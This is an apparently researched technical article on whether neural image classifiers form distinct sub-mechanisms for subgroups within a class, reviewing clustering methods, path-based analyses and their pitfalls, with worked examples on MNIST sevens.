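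They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNets on CIFAR-100, using either its 100 classes or the 20 superclasses that group them. To produce networks of varying quality, they changed eight settings, including learning rate, network depth and data augmentation (training on shifted and flipped copies of the images). Most of the networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy, so the differences in test accuracy came from how well they generalised.

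Networks with more variation within classes generalised better. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer compared the ranking by r with the ranking by generalisation, using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every one. They calculated it for each setting separately and averaged the results, so that no single setting could account for the whole relationship. The coefficient was 0.73 for the superclasses, 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.84 for CIFAR-10, which means that the CIFAR-10 rankings agree on about 92% of pairs. The best rival measures, which are based on how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights, reached 0.47, 0.48 and 0.68.

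A high standard deviation doesn't show that a class forms groups. If half of a class has a value of −1 and the other half has 1, the standard deviation is 1, but it is also 1 if the values are spread evenly from about −1.73 to 1.73. Another measure does test for groups, using units that separate one subclass from the rest of its superclass in networks trained on superclasses. It had a coefficient of 0.71. In one network, a unit gradually came to separate rockets from the rest of their superclass, although the training labels didn't include rockets. Very few subclasses had a unit as selective as that.

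In *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, Carbonnelle (2022) later proposed how such units arise. He trained small networks on synthetic data in which each class consisted of known clusters. For a given unit and class, training raised the average pre-activation of the clusters that already activated the unit most and lowered that of the clusters that activated it least. Some units therefore separated clusters of the same class more strongly than they separated clusters of different classes. Through this "winner-take-most" process, training on class labels alone can produce units for particular subgroups, at least in simple synthetic data.

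The link with accuracy is a correlation, and recent work complicates it. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), which studies texture classifiers, treats low within-class variance as the ideal. On two texture collections, fine-tuning a network with mathematically designed filters reduced this variance and improved test accuracy. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it deliberately reduces within-class spread by adding a penalty to the training loss. This raised a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.9% to 72.3%, and from 56.7% to 58.8% on the hardest third of the classes.

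The findings may conflict because they concern different layers. The penalty acts on the activations that feed the logits, while Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer selected the most variable units from the whole network. When they measured each layer separately, variation within classes tended to increase with depth and then dropped sharply in the layer before the output. A network could therefore generalise well by distinguishing subgroups in its middle layers and merging them at the end, as network A does with the added unit S.

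### Subclasses hidden by coarse labels

To test whether the last layer merges subgroups completely, Yang and colleagues combined the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, each with two known subgroups: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, and deer and truck. They trained a ResNet on the five combined labels until it showed neural collapse, with the activations in five tight groups.

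Each of those groups contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. Yang and colleagues used an algorithm to split each combined class into two clusters without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the same activations, with the ten clusters as labels. It identified the original ten classes in the test images with over 93% accuracy, about as good as the same network trained on all ten original labels. The smaller groups were still visible after 1,000 epochs of training.

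The grouping came from the images as well as from the labels. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each of the ten original classes into two, giving 20 labels. Early in training, the activations still moved towards ten groups. The 20 labels had more influence later, but the original ten classes remained detectable.

They also proved that such groups form in a simplified case, a network with one hidden layer trained on four well-separated clusters, two for each label. The proof requires the number of training examples to be much smaller than the cube root of the number of input values. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the cube root is about 9, so the theorem can't apply to a network trained on thousands of digits, and the case that real classifiers retain such groups depends on the experiments.

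Yang and colleagues saw the smaller groups in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. Their evidence is also limited because an airplane and a dog have much less in common than two ways of writing a seven. The separation was weaker when they trained a ResNet on the natural superclasses of CIFAR-100. Among vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs also mixed with lobsters.

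Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, tested the effect of similarity on a larger scale. They grouped ImageNet classes into 13 superclasses of four classes each and trained networks on the superclass labels alone. They then clustered the activations within each superclass and scored how well the clusters matched the four classes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The scores for natural superclasses were low but above zero. When they assigned the classes to superclasses at random, the scores rose substantially in both VGG and ResNet.

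Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that when the parts of a class have little in common, the simplest solution for a network may be to learn separate features for each part and combine them into one label. When the parts are similar, the network may rely on the features they share. This account is plausible, but they inferred it from clusters and did not ablate anything. If it is right, plain and crossed sevens, which share most of their strokes, are more likely to share a mechanism than airplanes and dogs grouped under one label.

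Two training runs with the same architecture and data had similar scores but often assigned the images to different clusters, especially with natural superclasses. Many of the groups found in a single trained network may therefore be particular to that network. The architecture also mattered, with vision transformers scoring lower than ResNets.

### Digit templates in small MNIST networks

The closest evidence on sevens comes from a short research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues tried to understand very small MNIST classifiers with one to three layers of 16 to 64 ReLU units each. They started with digit classifiers because they expected them to be easier to understand than language models, but found them harder than expected and moved on to language models.

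They used dictionary learning, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a longer list that the algorithm learns. Each direction is a candidate feature. The list can have more directions than there are units because a network may store many features as overlapping patterns across the same units, which is called superposition. The features interfere little with each other if only a few are active at once.

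The features often matched individual digits, and a digit often had several features, each for a slightly different way of drawing it. Jermyn and colleagues took this to suggest template matching, in which the network compares an image with several stored versions of each digit. A network with no hidden layer has only one general template per digit, so having several would be a natural improvement. They found no features for parts of digits, such as edges or loops, though they had considered that the network might combine such parts.

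They also multiplied the features' directions by the output weights and found that the results favoured the matching digits. A feature for zeros, for example, raised the logit for "zero". They considered this their strongest evidence that the features were real, but it can't show that two templates use different mechanisms. If dictionary learning returned the directions (1, 0) for plain sevens and (1, 1) for crossed sevens in network B, where unit V is idle, both would add 1 to the logit for "seven", all of it from U.

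Jermyn and colleagues could not tell whether they had found the network's "true features" or just clusters of similar images. They had hoped the reconstruction error would abruptly level off at some number of features, which would indicate how many there really were, but it never did. To reconstruct the activations accurately, they needed either about as many features as images in the dataset or many active features per image. To their knowledge, nobody had a mechanistic account of how even these simple networks classify digits. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, so the notes' hypothesis about sevens still needs testing.

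### Variation that does not reach the logits

Taken together, the experiments make it likely that many classifiers keep some differences within a class, and that these form distinct groups when the subgroups look very different. This satisfies only the first premise for those classes, since the differences may, like the idle unit V, have no effect on the logits. If two images have last-layer activation vectors h₁ and h₂, and w is the vector of output weights for their class, their logits for that class differ by

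w · (h₁ − h₂)

which is zero whenever the difference between the activations is at right angles to w. Suppose a last layer has 512 units and the network has five classes. The five weight vectors span at most five directions, so the activations can vary in at least 507 others without changing any logit. In effect, the network has room for hundreds of such idle units.

Yang and colleagues could still have separated the activations of airplanes and dogs, and reached the same 93%, if those activations differed only in directions that don't affect any logit.

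## Finding subgroups by clustering activations

Yang and colleagues already knew which two classes each of their combined labels contained. A researcher who suspects that "seven" has subgroups, but has no labels for them, can use a clustering algorithm to find candidates. The algorithm takes activation vectors and returns groups of similar ones. These groups can support only the first premise, that the activations of a class form groups. Even that premise needs separate checks, because many algorithms return groups even when the data contain none.

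### The procedure

1. Collect images of one class and decide whether to keep those the network misclassifies.
2. Run the images through the network and record the activation vector at one layer. In a convolutional layer, researchers often average each channel's values into a single number.
3. Put the vectors on a common scale, for example by dividing each one by its length or by giving every unit the same variance.
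4. If the layer has many units, reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variance, while UMAP, a nonlinear method, tries to keep neighbouring points together.
5. Run the clustering algorithm.
6. Choose the number of clusters.
7. Look at the images in each cluster and describe what they have in common.
8. Repeat with new random seeds, new samples of images and, if possible, a retrained network.

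Researchers make these choices differently. Nguyen and Kornblith scaled each vector to length one before clustering within their superclasses, and this made the clusters match the known classes better. They then used Ward's method, which starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that least increases the spread within clusters. *Clustered Calibration* (2025), which corrects a classifier's confidence separately for each group of inputs, compares vectors by the angle between them and gives each image a degree of membership in every cluster instead of assigning it to one.

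### Three clustering algorithms

The most common algorithm, k-means, divides the images into K clusters so as to minimise

J = Σₖ Σ_{i in cluster k} ‖hᵢ − μₖ‖²

where hᵢ is the activation vector of image i and μₖ is the centre of cluster k, the average of its members. The algorithm starts with K guesses for the centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Different guesses can lead to different results, so researchers usually run it several times and keep the result with the lowest J. The method works best when the groups are compact, roughly round and similar in spread.

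A Gaussian mixture treats the activations as samples from K bell-shaped clouds:

p(h) = Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here πₖ is the share of images in cloud k, μₖ is its centre, and the covariance Σₖ describes its size and shape. Unlike k-means clusters, the clouds can be stretched, tilted and of very different sizes. Each image also has a probability of belonging to each cloud, rather than a single assignment. But if a real group is curved or lopsided, the mixture may use several clouds to cover it.

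HDBSCAN assumes only that groups are dense regions separated by sparser ones, so a group can have any shape. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size instead of K, and the algorithm leaves images in sparse regions unassigned. Density is hard to estimate when a layer has hundreds of units and the class has few images. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) applies HDBSCAN to attribution scores instead of activations and recovers two subgroups built into one simulated class.

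### Two clusters in a class without groups

Suppose sevens differ only in slant, which varies evenly from −30 to 30 degrees, and one unit's activation equals the slant. The class then has no groups. Values that vary evenly over a range of width w have variance w²/12, so the variance of the slants is 60²/12 = 300.

With K = 2, k-means divides the sevens at 0 degrees and puts the centres at −15 and 15. Each half covers 30 degrees and has a variance of 30²/12 = 75, so the clusters explain 1 − 75/300 = 75% of the variance. A researcher looking at the members would see left-leaning sevens in one cluster and right-leaning sevens in the other, and could easily mistake them for two subgroups.

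Real groups could give almost the same figure. If the slants came from two bell-shaped groups centred on −15 and 15, each with a variance of 75, the total variance would still be 300 and k-means would explain about 78% of it. Adding clusters doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because the explained share rises in both. For the evenly distributed slants, K clusters explain 1 − 1/K² of the variance, which is 89% with three clusters and 94% with four.

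The silhouette score, a common way to choose K, fails here too. For each image it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other images in the same cluster and b is the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The score is 1 for an image far from every other cluster and 0 for one on a boundary. For the evenly distributed slants, the average is about 0.63 with two clusters and 0.59 with three, so a researcher who picked the highest score would choose two. The silhouette has no value for K = 1, so it can never favour leaving the class whole.

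### Checks against false groups

One check is a null model, meaning artificial data that resemble the real data but contain no groups. The researcher clusters both in the same way and compares the results. Artificial slants spread evenly from −30 to 30 would also give 75%, so the real 75% would not be evidence of groups. This comparison depends on the shape of the artificial data. Two clusters explain about 64% of the variance in a single bell-shaped distribution, so evenly spread slants would look grouped by comparison.

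The gap statistic turns this comparison into a rule for choosing K:

Gap(K) = average of log W*(K) − log W(K)

W(K) is the average squared distance from the images to their cluster centres, and W*(K) is the same quantity for artificial data distributed evenly over the same range. For the slants, the two are nearly equal at every K, so the gap stays near zero and gives no reason to use more than one cluster. If half the slants instead lay between −20 and −10 and the other half between 10 and 20, going from one cluster to two would reduce W from 233 to 8.3, but W* only from 133 to 33. The gap would rise from −0.56 to 1.39, which supports two clusters.

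A unimodality test checks whether the values have a single peak. The evenly distributed slants pass as a single group because they have no dip in the middle, while the slants with an empty middle fail. To test activation vectors, a researcher can project them onto the line between two cluster centres. In a layer with many units and few images, k-means can find a line along which even random data separate, so it is safer to find the line with half of the images and test the other half.

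The researcher can also check whether the clusters are stable by clustering several random subsets and measuring how well the assignments agree. One measure is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. This check alone would not detect the slant problem. With samples of 1,000 sevens, the boundary between the two clusters would typically move by only about half a degree, so nearly every image would stay in the same cluster.

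Resampling would reveal the problem if the class varied in more than one way. If a second unit's activations varied with stroke thickness as evenly and as widely as the first unit's varied with slant, dividing the sevens by either property would reduce J equally, and the clusters could change from one sample to the next. Resampling can therefore provide evidence against groups, when the clusters are unstable, but not evidence for them.

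*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) detects faulty products in photographs. It fits Gaussian mixtures to the activations of normal products and starts with the number of clusters that best predicts held-out images. It accepts the clusters only if they are well separated, none is small and they are stable under resampling. Otherwise it tries the next smaller number, down to one. The method split connectors into their three types and kept most product categories as single groups. It also split juice bottles into four clusters, although there were only three fruits, because the banana bottles formed two. The rule against small clusters prevents some false groups, but it could also discard a rare subgroup such as crossed sevens.

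### Layer, scale and pixels

Clusters can also depend on how strongly each unit varies. Suppose one unit responds to brightness, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, while another is 1 for crossed sevens and 0 for plain ones, with equal numbers of each. Splitting the images by brightness reduces the variance by 625, and splitting them by crossbar reduces it by 0.25, so k-means with two clusters splits them by brightness. If the researcher first rescales both units to a variance of 1, the reductions are 0.75 and 1, and k-means splits them by crossbar. Neither scale reflects how much the units affect the logit, and equalising the variances can magnify units that have no effect on it.

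The layer whose clusters best match the known subclasses varies between architectures. Nguyen and Kornblith found that it was near the output in a ResNet, but was the first of the three fully connected layers in a VGG network. When they added batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, the VGG network's best layer moved earlier, but its clusters did not match the subclasses any better.

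Clusters may also reflect visible differences already present in the pixels. Crossed sevens have extra dark pixels across the stem, which could affect the activations of almost any early layer, even in an untrained network. Clustering the raw pixels and the activations of an untrained copy therefore provides a useful baseline. If the same groups appear there, they reflect differences between the images rather than anything the network learned.

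Agreement between training runs doesn't remove this concern. When Nguyen and Kornblith trained VGG networks on natural superclasses, the clusters from different runs tended to agree most in the first convolutional layer, which is closest to the pixels. The most reproducible clusters may therefore be the least informative about what training added.

Two-dimensional plots can mislead as well. Researchers often judge clusters by eye on a t-SNE map, the kind of plot Srivastava and colleagues used to display ten digits. Earlier theory shows that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated groups, but clusters on the map don't always reflect clusters in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which the map has two clear clusters although all the original distances are nearly equal. It also proves that any well-clustered map could have come from strongly separated groups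 or, unchanged, from groups with arbitrarily weak separation, so the width of a gap on the map doesn't measure the gap between the activations.

A map can also fail to show clusters that exist in the activations. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) shows that when many points lie at roughly equal distances in different directions, the best map can put nearly all of them in the same place. The checks described above should therefore use the original vectors, with the map only as an illustration.

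### GEORGE

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) introduces GEORGE, a method for classifiers that perform badly on unlabelled subgroups. GEORGE clusters a trained network's activations within each class, then trains a new network to do well on the cluster with the highest loss. Only the clustering stage is relevant to the search for sub-circuits.

GEORGE assumes that a class is a mixture of meaningful subgroups, each forming a bell-shaped cloud in some space of features, and that the network's last layer before the logits approximates this space. Sohoni and colleagues also argue that subgroups with different accuracy must be separable to some degree in that layer. The predicted label depends only on the layer's activations, so if two subgroups of a class had identical distributions of activations, the network would be equally accurate on both. However, separable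 subgroups can have the same accuracy. Network A separates plain and crossed sevens completely but labels both correctly.

The clustering has four steps:

1. Record the activations in the last layer before the logits.
2. Reduce them to two dimensions with UMAP, or to a single number, the position of the activation vector relative to the boundary between the two labels.
3. Fit Gaussian mixtures with 2 to 10 clusters to each class and keep the one with the highest average silhouette score.
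4. Split each cluster into five, and keep a smaller cluster only if it improves the silhouette score of its members and is not too small.

GEORGE includes the last step because Sohoni and colleagues found that ordinary k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. The search starts at two clusters, so GEORGE always divides a class, even one with no subgroups. It would split the evenly distributed slants, for example.

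The researchers tested GEORGE on subgroups with known labels. In the table, precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that the cluster contains. "Digits 5 to 9" is one of two classes in a version of MNIST from which they removed 95% of the eights. As an alternative, they clustered the activations of BiT, a separate network trained on a much larger image collection.

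| Class | Subgroup | Share of class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9 | eights | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Waterbirds | on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds | on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond faces in CelebA | men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond faces, BiT activations | men | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

GEORGE reached at least these values in 80% of trials for the eights and in every trial for the others. The clusters contained most of each subgroup but usually many other images too. In the cluster that best matched blond men, about six in seven faces were of women.

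For the birds and the faces, GEORGE used the single number instead of UMAP. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially selects the images the network misclassified or nearly misclassified. These clusters can help improve a classifier, but they group images by difficulty, and two images can be difficult for unrelated reasons.

The BiT result shows that a cluster can match a subgroup without revealing how the classifier works. Clustering BiT's activations isolated blond men much better than clustering the classifier's own, although BiT was not used to label the faces. BiT's clusters also had a lower silhouette score, so they would have failed GEORGE's selection rule. On the digits, the eights never formed their own cluster in BiT's activations but usually did in the trained classifier's. Here, training on the task seems to have made the subgroup easier to find.

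In 60% of trials on the digits, GEORGE also split the sevens into two clusters of different styles, one of them small and made up largely of crossed sevens. The network's accuracy on that cluster was below 90%. This is direct evidence that a trained network can separate the two forms without labels for them. But a mechanism shared by both forms would also produce a separate cluster and lower accuracy if it responded more weakly to crossed sevens. Sohoni and colleagues did not ablate any units to test this.

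The results depended on the number of clusters and the network's architecture. The retrained network's accuracy on its worst digit was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5, 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100. The best of these choices, 5, was also the number of digits in each class. A small convolutional network separated the digits within a class much more clearly than a network with only fully connected layers.

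The more recent *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) divides each class into easy and hard branches. The hard branch contained 75.1% of the landbirds on water, 60.3% of the blond men and 44.7% of the eights. Rare subgroups are thus still difficult to recover, especially ones as rare as the eights.

### Cluster Paths

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) clusters several layers, where GEORGE clusters only one, and describes each image by the sequence of clusters it falls into. It runs k-means separately on the activations of each chosen layer, using images of all classes together. For a new image, it records the number of the nearest centre at each layer. An image nearest to centre 2 in the first chosen layer, centre 5 in the next and centre 1 in the last has the path 2→5→1.

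They hypothesise that if two inputs follow the same path, the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts and will treat them similarly. If so, a few numbers could summarise a computation that involves thousands of units. A path doesn't specify which units or connections carried out the computation, so it is not a circuit. Kroeger and Bindschaedler say that it provides statistical correlation rather than causal evidence.

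Their first experiment used a cue they had planted themselves. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10 photographs, adding a red patch to 90% of the cats and a blue patch to 90% of the dogs. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on similar test images but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it was relying almost entirely on the patches. The paths reflected this:

| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patch |
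|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | mixed colours |

The cats mostly follow two paths, one for those with a red patch and one for many of those without. The two paths differ only in the last layer, where Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered the network's output. The paths reflected a cue that mattered, but the evidence that it mattered was the fall in accuracy when the patches were changed.

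In the main experiment, a network classified CelebA faces as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair, with 87% test accuracy. Kroeger and Bindschaedler grouped the activations from 10,000 training images into five clusters at each of four layers. Of the 5⁴ = 625 possible paths through these clusters, 131 occurred. About 60% of the images followed the ten most common paths, and about 93% followed the top 40.

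These figures don't mean that the network has 131 mechanisms, or even ten, because the number of possible paths depends on the number of clusters chosen. Two clusters per layer would have allowed at most 16 paths. A few common paths and many rare ones can also arise when the images don't form groups. Suppose two layers both encode the evenly distributed slants, and k-means puts the boundary at −1 degree in one layer and at 1 degree in the other. About 48% of the sevens would follow each of two common paths, and the remaining 3%, with slants between the boundaries, would follow a third.

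Kroeger and Bindschaedler also applied the method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with 20 clusters in each of three layers and 100 at the output. About 150,000 images followed only 28,712 of the 800,000 possible paths, which they take as a sign that the network concentrates on relatively few routes. But that many images could have covered at most 19% of the paths, and each path that occurred had about five images on average. A language model described several first-layer clusters by colour or background, such as "cool blue hues", which fits the concern that early clusters reflect pixel values.

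### Faithfulness and stability of the paths

To measure faithfulness, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the hair network's output from the path alone. Its accuracy depended on which layers were in the path and how finely they divided the last one:

| Information in the path | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Last layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
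| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the last | 81% |
| All layers, 10 clusters in the last | 88% |
| All layers, 15 clusters in the last | about 90% |

The earlier layers clearly contain information about the label. The highest scores are less informative, because the last layer consists of the logits, which alone determine the label. Faithfulness also can't show whether two paths within a class are different. If two paths both lead to "blond", the forest can predict the label equally well with the two merged into one.

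The stability tests compared the path of each image with the path of an altered copy. Path agreement is the share of layers in which the image and its copy fall into the same cluster, so a change in one of four layers gives 75%. With light noise, agreement was at least 97%. At a higher noise level, it fell to 90%, while accuracy was still 93%. Shifting the images by up to 5% of their width and height reduced agreement to about 81%, and adding rotation of up to 10 degrees and rescaling of up to 10% reduced it to about 77%. Accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher under all these shifts, rotations and rescalings.

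Kroeger and Bindschaedler interpret this as an early sign of change inside the network before its labels go wrong. It also means the path can change when the same face moves slightly within the frame, so a different path need not indicate a different kind of face. The tests used fixed clusters, one random seed and one trained hair network, so they don't show whether new clusters or another training run would produce the same paths.

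Rare paths can also help flag unusual inputs. In a variant that clusters summary statistics of each layer with Gaussian mixtures, path rarity distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images with a score of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. However, an unusual input could still pass through the ordinary mechanism.

The experiments support one part of the hypothesis, that images on the same path tend to receive the same label. The evidence for shared intermediate concepts is weaker and comes mainly from looking at the images. For example, one path to "grey" contained men in formal suits, while another contained men and women in photographs with yellow or pink tints. The two paths differed only in the first of the four layers. The patch experiment tests one concept more rigorously, but the researchers planted that concept, and it mainly separates two classes.

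Kroeger and Bindschaedler did not test whether images on the same path depend on the same units. Their hypothesis also doesn't claim that images on different paths use different mechanisms, which a search for sub-circuits would need. In network B with the idle unit V, plain and crossed sevens both depend on U, but they would follow two paths that differ only at the start, as the two paths to "grey" do. To test whether the grey-haired faces are a similar case, a researcher would have to ablate the units that separate the two paths and measure the change in the "grey" logit for each group.

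## Clustering what contributed to the decision

Clustering the units' contributions to the logit instead of their activations tests the second premise, which is that the groups differ in what drives the logit.

In the last layer, a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight on the logit. In network B, the idle unit V splits the sevens into two activation clusters, but its weight is zero, so the contributions of U and V are (1, 0) for both kinds of seven and the two clusters become one. In network A, the contributions of P and X equal their activations, so the two clusters remain. Contributions also reduce the problem of scale, because all are measured in units of the logit. A brightness unit with values up to 100 can dominate the clustering only if it has a large effect on the logit.

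Clustering by contribution can still separate images that share a mechanism. The single unit W contributes 1 for plain sevens and 2 for crossed ones, which makes two clusters. Dividing each image's contributions by its logit would merge the two clusters.

### Contributions of pixels

The contributions of individual pixels are the simplest to compare. Spectral relevance analysis, for example, uses them to group images. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, divides the difference between the output for one image and the average output among the pixels. Each pixel's share is the average change in output when that pixel is added to different sets of other pixels.

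SHAP values depend only on a network's inputs and outputs, so they are the same for networks A and B, which have the same logit for all eight inputs. If the calculation starts from a blank image, the top bar and the stem contribute 0.5 each and the crossbar contributes 0, for both kinds of seven and in both networks. The pixel contributions therefore form a single group even in network A, which has two sub-circuits. In the network with the single unit W, they form two groups even though it has no sub-circuits.

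*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* uses simulated data in which points in one class have first and second coordinates of opposite signs, so a point can belong to the class in two ways. The raw data do not cluster, but the SHAP values form two clusters, one for each combination of signs. The same two clusters appear for a decision tree, an ensemble of trees and a neural network. These models compute their answers very differently, so the clusters reflect the rule that links inputs to labels rather than the internal mechanism of any one model.

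Pixel contributions can also hide differences that a network clearly detects. The same paper mapped the SHAP values of 5,000 MNIST test images for a convolutional network trained to 98% accuracy. Fives, sevens, eights and nines formed clusters, but the other six digits merged into one. The proposed explanation is that a convolutional network detects a stroke wherever it appears, but the stroke falls on different pixels in different images, so the SHAP values don't line up. The paper did not test this explanation or look for subgroups within a digit. If the explanation is right, crossbars at different heights would cause the same problem. A lack of clusters in pixel contributions is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses a single mechanism.

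Using the contributions of internal units avoids part of this problem, because a researcher can add up a channel's contribution over all positions. A crossbar detector then counts equally wherever the crossbar is.

### Critical data routing paths

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the channels that matter to each individual image. They froze a trained network and gave every channel a gate, a number λ that multiplies the channel's output. The gates start at 1, cannot be negative and can rise to 10. For each image, the method adjusts them for 30 steps to minimise

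L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + 0.05 × Σ λₖ

where pᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to class i, and qᵢ is the probability with the gates in place. The first term keeps the gated network's output close to the original, an approach called distillation. The second is a charge on the gates, like the one used to find class circuits in the CIFAR-10 network. From the 30 steps, the method keeps the gates with the lowest loss that leave the top label unchanged, even if that label is wrong. The channels whose gates remain open form the image's critical data routing path.

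Wang and colleagues applied this method to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The paths contained on average 13.5% of the channels in VGG-16 and, according to the supplementary material, 12.0% in ResNet-50. In VGG-16, setting only the top 1% of each path's channels to zero reduced accuracy by at least a third, and removing the whole path reduced it nearly to zero. Each path therefore matters for its own image, but the experiment doesn't show whether other images of the class need the same path.

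To look for groups within a class, Wang and colleagues joined the roughly 4,000 gate values of each image into one vector and used agglomerative clustering, of which Ward's method is one form. They describe three clusters for each of four classes:

| Class | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Tench (a fish) | side views of the fish; anglers squatting with their catch; hard images, including a rotated one |
| Bald eagle | heads; single perched eagles against a clear background; one image of two eagles in a distant tree |
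| Acoustic guitar | singers playing on stage; guitars seen from the front; hard images |
| Car wheel | car bodies with wheels; single wheels seen from the front; hard images |

The clusters are easy to recognise. For 100 random ImageNet classes, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which of two groupings had more consistent images. They chose the clusters of routing paths 52% of the time and the clusters of activations from VGG-16's last pooling layer 22% of the time, and saw no difference 26% of the time. But this test measures how alike the images look. A photo of an angler holding a tench also shows hands, clothing and a riverbank. Channels that respond to these may help the network recognise the tench, or they may only help reproduce the network's probabilities for other classes.

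The penalty on the gates can also create differences between paths. Suppose two channels carry the same information, with activations of 1.0 and 1.1 on one image and 1.1 and 1.0 on another, and their sum must stay at 2.1 for the next layer. Leaving both gates at 1 gives a total gate value of 2. Closing the weaker channel and raising the gate of the stronger one to 1.91 gives the same sum with a total gate value of only 1.91. The best gates therefore select opposite channels for the two images, although the network treats them almost identically. Thirty steps may not be enough to reach this solution, but the penalty favours it whenever channels are redundant.

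Paths can also be too similar to reveal a difference. Wang and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that the network labelled it "tiger cat". The paths for the two classes overlapped so much that they barely showed the change. Two subgroups of one class could have paths at least as similar.

### Neuron path coverage

In software testing, programmers measure how many of a program's possible paths their tests exercise. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, wanted a similar measure for neural networks, and based their definition of a path on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

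LRP starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each one added. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, in the same way, layer by layer. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received an input of 2 from one unit and 1 from another, LRP assigns 4 to the first and 2 to the second. In each layer, the path contains just enough of the units with the highest positive relevance for their total to exceed a chosen share of the logit.

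For MNIST, Xie and colleagues used a five-layer convolutional network with 99.1% accuracy and set the share to 80%. An image's path contained on average 12.8% of each layer's units. Setting these units to zero changed the label of 95.8% of images, while setting all the others to zero changed only 1.9%. So an image's path is nearly both necessary and sufficient for its label.

They then recorded each path as a list of ones and zeros and used k-means to divide each class's paths into clusters. For each cluster, they built a common path from the units that appear in more than a certain share of its paths. The table compares one common path per class with four on the MNIST network.

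| Common paths per class | Minimum share of images | Units in the path | Labels changed without the path | Labels changed with only the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 12.5% | 78.8% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 80% | 14.6% | 94.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 16.9% | 93.6% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 60% | 16.7% | 94.5% | 2.4% |

At a minimum share of 80%, four paths do much better than one, but they also contain more units. At 60%, the paths are almost the same size and perform almost equally well. Xie and colleagues interpret their overall results as support for clustering, but this comparison suggests that one path per digit can do about as well as four.

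The 60% rule makes this test more informative than the usual test of a pooled circuit. A unit enters the class's single path only if it appears in the paths of more than 60% of the images, so the path can't combine parts that each serve only a minority of images. The path preserved the label for 97.7% of the images, so most images of a digit seem to share a set of units that is sufficient for the label. The other 2.3% could still include a rare subgroup, such as crossed sevens, and the result doesn't show whether the path would reject other digits.

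### How much of the similarity gap comes from the clustering

Xie and colleagues' main evidence for different decision logic within a class is the similarity of the paths, which they measure by calculating the Jaccard similarity in each layer and averaging over the layers. In network C, for example, a plain seven depends on U in the first layer and Q in the second, while a crossed seven depends on U and V in the first and R in the second. The similarity is 1/2 in the first layer and 0 in the second, so the average is 0.25.

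For the MNIST network, with four clusters per class, they report these averages:

| Pairs of images | Path similarity |
|---|---|
| Same class | 0.628 |
| Different classes | 0.391 |
| Same cluster | 0.708 |
| Same class, different clusters | 0.381 |

Two images of the same digit in different clusters thus have slightly less similar paths than two images of different digits. Xie and colleagues conclude that images of one class can follow different decision logic. The gap between 0.708 and 0.381 is partly a product of k-means, which chooses the clusters to make paths within them similar. For lists of ones and zeros, the squared distance that k-means minimises is the number of units in which two paths differ, so it would produce some gap in almost any class.

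A class without groups can produce a gap of about the same size. Suppose the path of every seven is a run of 100 neighbouring units, and its starting point moves evenly over 75 positions as the slant changes. The average similarity within the class would be about 0.63, as in the MNIST network. K-means with four clusters would divide the range into four equal pieces. Similarity would then be about 0.89 within clusters and 0.55 between them, a gap of 0.34 compared with the reported 0.33.

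The gap would be much smaller under other patterns of variation, for instance if each unit entered or left the paths independently of the others. Interpreting the figure therefore requires applying the same clustering to a null model with the same average similarity but no groups.

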